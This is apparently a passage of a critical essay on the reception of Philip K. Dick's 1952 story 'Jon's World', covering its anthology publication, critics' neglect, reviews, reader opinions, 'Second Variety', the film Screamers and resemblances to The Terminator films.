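Dick was a magazine writer who had not yet published a book when *Time to Come* appeared in April 1954. The anthology did well and, according to Black Gate, stayed in print in one edition or another for fifteen years. Many people must have read "Jon's World" in that time, though most probably bought the book for Asimov or Clarke. The compiler of the fan bibliography found no review from 1954 or 1955 that singled out Dick's story.

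Magazines began to review Dick regularly once he started publishing books. *Book Reviews from the SF Press*, a compilation on a Dick fan site, opens with Anthony Boucher's review of Dick's first novel, *Solar Lottery*, in the August 1955 issue of *Fantasy & Science Fiction*. In April 1956 Boucher praised *A Handful of Darkness*, a collection of fifteen Dick stories published only in Britain. He pointed out that only one of them had appeared in a book before, and wondered why anthologists, himself included, had neglected Dick. One anthologist, Derleth, had taken a Dick story two years earlier.

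The academic critics who began writing about Dick in the 1970s were mainly interested in his novels. Suvin (1975), in *P.K. Dick's Opus*, divided Dick's career into three periods and described the first, from 1952 to 1962, as an apprenticeship leading to *The Man in the High Castle*. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson also called the early stories "apprentice" fiction, as Barlow notes in *Reality, Religion, and Politics in the Fiction of Philip K. Dick*. Critics who take this view have little reason to examine a story from October 1952.

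Barlow finds the same themes in the early stories and the last novels. He observes that Dick might portray robots as helpful to people in one story and dangerous in the next. "Jon's World" does both, since Kastner dreams of robots that plant fields while he looks down at robots that kill.

The way Derleth published "Jon's World" probably hurt it too. The story never ran in a magazine, so a historian working through the magazines would not come across it. The fan bibliography's entry for *James P. Crow* quotes a passage on one such historian, Thomas Clareson, who singled out two early Dick stories as significant in an article on the magazine *Planet Stories*. They were "The Infinities" and "James P. Crow", a satire in which human beings work as servants to robots.

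### Reviews of the collected stories

The 1987 edition of the collected stories put "Second Variety" and its sequel in the same volume. In the introduction, the novelist Norman Spinrad saw "a certain repetitiveness" in the volume but also "a uniquely Dickian sameness". T. S. Miller quotes both phrases in a 2011 Strange Horizons review of a later edition. Spinrad was describing the selection as a whole, so his remarks show little about what he thought of any one story.

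Miller counts "Second Variety" among Dick's most compelling works. He thinks an experienced reader will guess the main twist, but he admires the second one at the end, which he finds much grimmer and more substantial than a gimmick. He never names "Jon's World", the story that starts from that ending. He does list time travel, slipping realities, ash-covered worlds after a third world war and glimpses of another reality behind this one as typical of the volume, and "Jon's World" has all of these. Person, in *The Collected Stories of Phillip K. Dick, Volume 2*, also gives "Second Variety" more space than any other story and leaves out the sequel. Neither reviewer could discuss all twenty-seven stories, though Miller does discuss several he thinks are weak.

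The 2009 collection *The Variable Man and Other Stories* gave "Jon's World" a better chance because it left out "Second Variety". Publishers Weekly's review of the collection groups "Jon's World" with "James P. Crow" and "The Gun" as stories that self-repairing and replicating robots "populate". The verb fits "Jon's World" poorly, since the claws appear only briefly and most of the story takes place before their invention or in a world without them. The review also praises the detailed endnotes by the editor, Gregg Rickman. According to Miller, these notes include details such as where Dick's agency sent a story before it sold. For "Jon's World", such details might explain how the manuscript reached Derleth.

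### Readers online

The fullest judgement comes from the blog Reviews from My Couch, which places "Second Variety" twelfth and "Jon's World" thirteenth in *All 27 stories from PKD's 'Collected Stories, Vol. 2' (1987), ranked*. The reviewer likes how a small event in the past changes everything after it in "Jon's World", and he likes the story's sympathy for people who have visions. He thinks the lobotomy may be out of date for a story set in the future, though surgeons were still performing the operation when Dick wrote it.

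His complaint about "Second Variety" is that anyone who has seen one robot of a given model can't be fooled by its identical copies. The claws limit this problem by killing most of the people who find out, and the two armies barely talk to each other. But it is still a weakness in the design, and the sequel relies on it to explain how the Moon survived. Readers who share his complaint should find this part of "Jon's World" easier to believe than most people do.

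The reviewer also thinks that Jon's visions anticipate Dick's own "peek into another world" in the 1970s. In 1974 Dick had a series of experiences that he came to think might be contact with God, and he drew on them for his novel *Valis* (1981). In his review of the novel in *Book Reviews from the SF Press*, Thomas Disch picks out a passage in which Dick asks how anyone could tell such an encounter from a hallucination. Disch answers that nobody could, unless the person learned something they could not have known otherwise.

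Ryan asks Jon almost the same question in 1952, and the landscape outside the returning time ship is that kind of information, though it comes too late to help Jon. The comparison holds up well without crediting Dick with foresight, because he had been writing about private realities from the start. His first sale, "Roog" (1951), is about a dog that sees the garbagemen as monsters and can't make its owners understand. Dick later used "Roog" to ask, in a passage Barlow quotes, whether a schizophrenic's world might be as real as anyone else's.

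Jon's sight of another world has drawn at least one reader, but most of those who comment online respond to the time travel. The fan site *the world Dick made* posted its entry on 6 August 2019. Thirty people have rated *Time to Come* on Goodreads, giving the anthology an average of a little over three stars out of five. One reviewer there, in April 2020, thought "Jon's World" handled the butterfly effect "with solid if unspectacular results", a verdict that Black Gate repeats. Another called it a personal favourite in July 2023. A German reader, writing in March 2024, was disappointed by Asimov, Anderson and Clarke and liked Dick's story and Clark Ashton Smith's "Phoenix" best. These few opinions come from people who chose to read an old anthology, but they suggest that the story compares well with the others Derleth selected. Reviewers tend to overlook it in favour of "Second Variety".

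### The fame of "Second Variety"

Editors quickly took to "Second Variety." Everett Bleiler and T. E. Dikty included it in their 1954 volume of the year's best short novels, and Kingsley Amis and Robert Conquest chose it for *Spectrum II* in 1962. It later appeared in anthologies such as *Machines That Kill* (1984) and *Robot Warriors* (1991). In 2004 it was a finalist for the 1953 Retro-Hugo for best novelette. Science fiction fans give Retro-Hugos to work from years without a regular Hugo. The sequel, "Jon's World," came out too late to be eligible for the 1953 award.

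Dick valued "Second Variety" for another reason, writing that his "grand theme", the question of who is human and who only pretends to be, emerges most fully in it. That theme is nearly absent from "Jon's World". Ryan and Kastner see the human-looking claws from the air and soon know what they are, and nobody in the time ship suspects anyone else of being a machine. A critic tracing the origins of Dick's androids will therefore go to "Second Variety". The sequel belongs with his stories about unstable realities, where it competes with famous novels for attention.

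The Canadian film *Screamers* (1995), starring Peter Weller, adapts "Second Variety." It moves the war to a mining planet and replaces the Soviet Union and the United Nations with miners and mercenaries. Jason P. Vest, in *Future Imperfect* (2007), considers it more faithful than most films of Dick's work. Reviews were mixed, and it failed at the box office. Sheldon Wilson directed a follow-up, *Screamers: The Hunting* (2009), which sends a rescue team to the same planet and does not use the plot of Dick's own sequel.

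Even a failed film can bring people to a story. Jones (2021), in *Partial solutions to the menace*, a doctoral thesis on Dick and genre, argues that film and television have done more than anything else to introduce Dick to people outside science fiction fandom and scholarship. Jones also cites Howard Canaan's count of fifty-seven essays, collections and monographs on Dick published between 1988 and 2010, so the neglect of "Jon's World" can't be due to a lack of interest in its author.

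Jones takes his title from Dick's 1955 essay "Pessimism in Science Fiction". Dick argued that, under the threat of nuclear war, science fiction should do more than be apocalyptic and should offer at least a "partial solution to the menace". This argument may be the best starting point for a critic who wants to take "Jon's World" seriously. "Second Variety" ends with the human race apparently doomed, and within about three weeks Dick's agency had a sequel in which people survive and the war with the claws never happens. But his characters reach this solution by accident, so it gives readers little to imitate.

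### The comparison with *The Terminator*

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a machine that looks like a man travels back from a future war to kill the woman whose son will lead the human resistance. In SFFaudio's *3 Philip K. Dick stories that could have inspired THE TERMINATOR*, Jesse Willis finds elements of this plot in Dick's early work. In "The Skull" (1952), a man is sent into the past to kill someone whose identity he doesn't know. In "The Great C" (1953), a computer has used nuclear weapons against the people who built it, much as the computer Skynet does in the film. "Second Variety" has killer robots that pass for human.

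Willis argues that the film grew out of ideas common in 1950s science fiction. He doesn't claim that Cameron read all three works, and says his argument doesn't depend on it. As a clue, he notes that Cameron told the magazine *Starlog* in 1984 that he had read "all the old Ace paperback novels", and Ace had published "Second Variety" in a 1957 collection. This shows that Cameron could easily have come across the story, but it isn't evidence that he did or that he borrowed from it.

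The case for Harlan Ellison is stronger. Ellison wrote two episodes of the television series *The Outer Limits* about soldiers or fugitives from the future, and the film carries a credit to him. By his account, Cameron admitted in unpublished interview notes that he had "ripped-off" a couple of episodes. Willis suspects this is roughly what happened. The report of the admission comes from Ellison, who benefited from it, but nobody has produced anything comparable for Dick.

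"Jon's World" is missing from Willis's list, although it combines time travel with human-looking killer robots. Its plot is closer to the second film, *Terminator 2* (1991), in which Sarah Connor sets out to kill Miles Dyson, the engineer whose research will lead to Skynet. She can't go through with it, and Dyson instead helps to destroy his own work and dies in the process. In both plots, the research disappears and the researcher dies before anyone can build the machines. The film's characters destroy the research on purpose, however, whereas Ryan and Kastner want it for themselves. The resemblance is still strong, but the *Ace* clue doesn't help here, because four other publishers issued the paperbacks of *Time to Come*. The idea of stopping a disaster by going back to its inventor is also simple enough for two writers to have had it separately.

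### The claws in arguments about real machines

Writers who use Dick's claws to think about real technology also draw on "Second Variety", as in Taylor and Dorin's history of self-replicating machines and the 2026 essay *Avoiding the AI Apocalypse*. Their arguments depend on claws that are still developing, but in "Jon's World" the claws are already extinct when the story begins.

The sequel's own premise, that people who have survived such machines would go looking for the design again, has attracted less attention. But the Goodreads reader who named the story as a favourite in 2023 added "Gee, what could go wrong???" after explaining that Ryan and Kastner hope to use Schonerman's lost work to develop robots and artificial intelligence.
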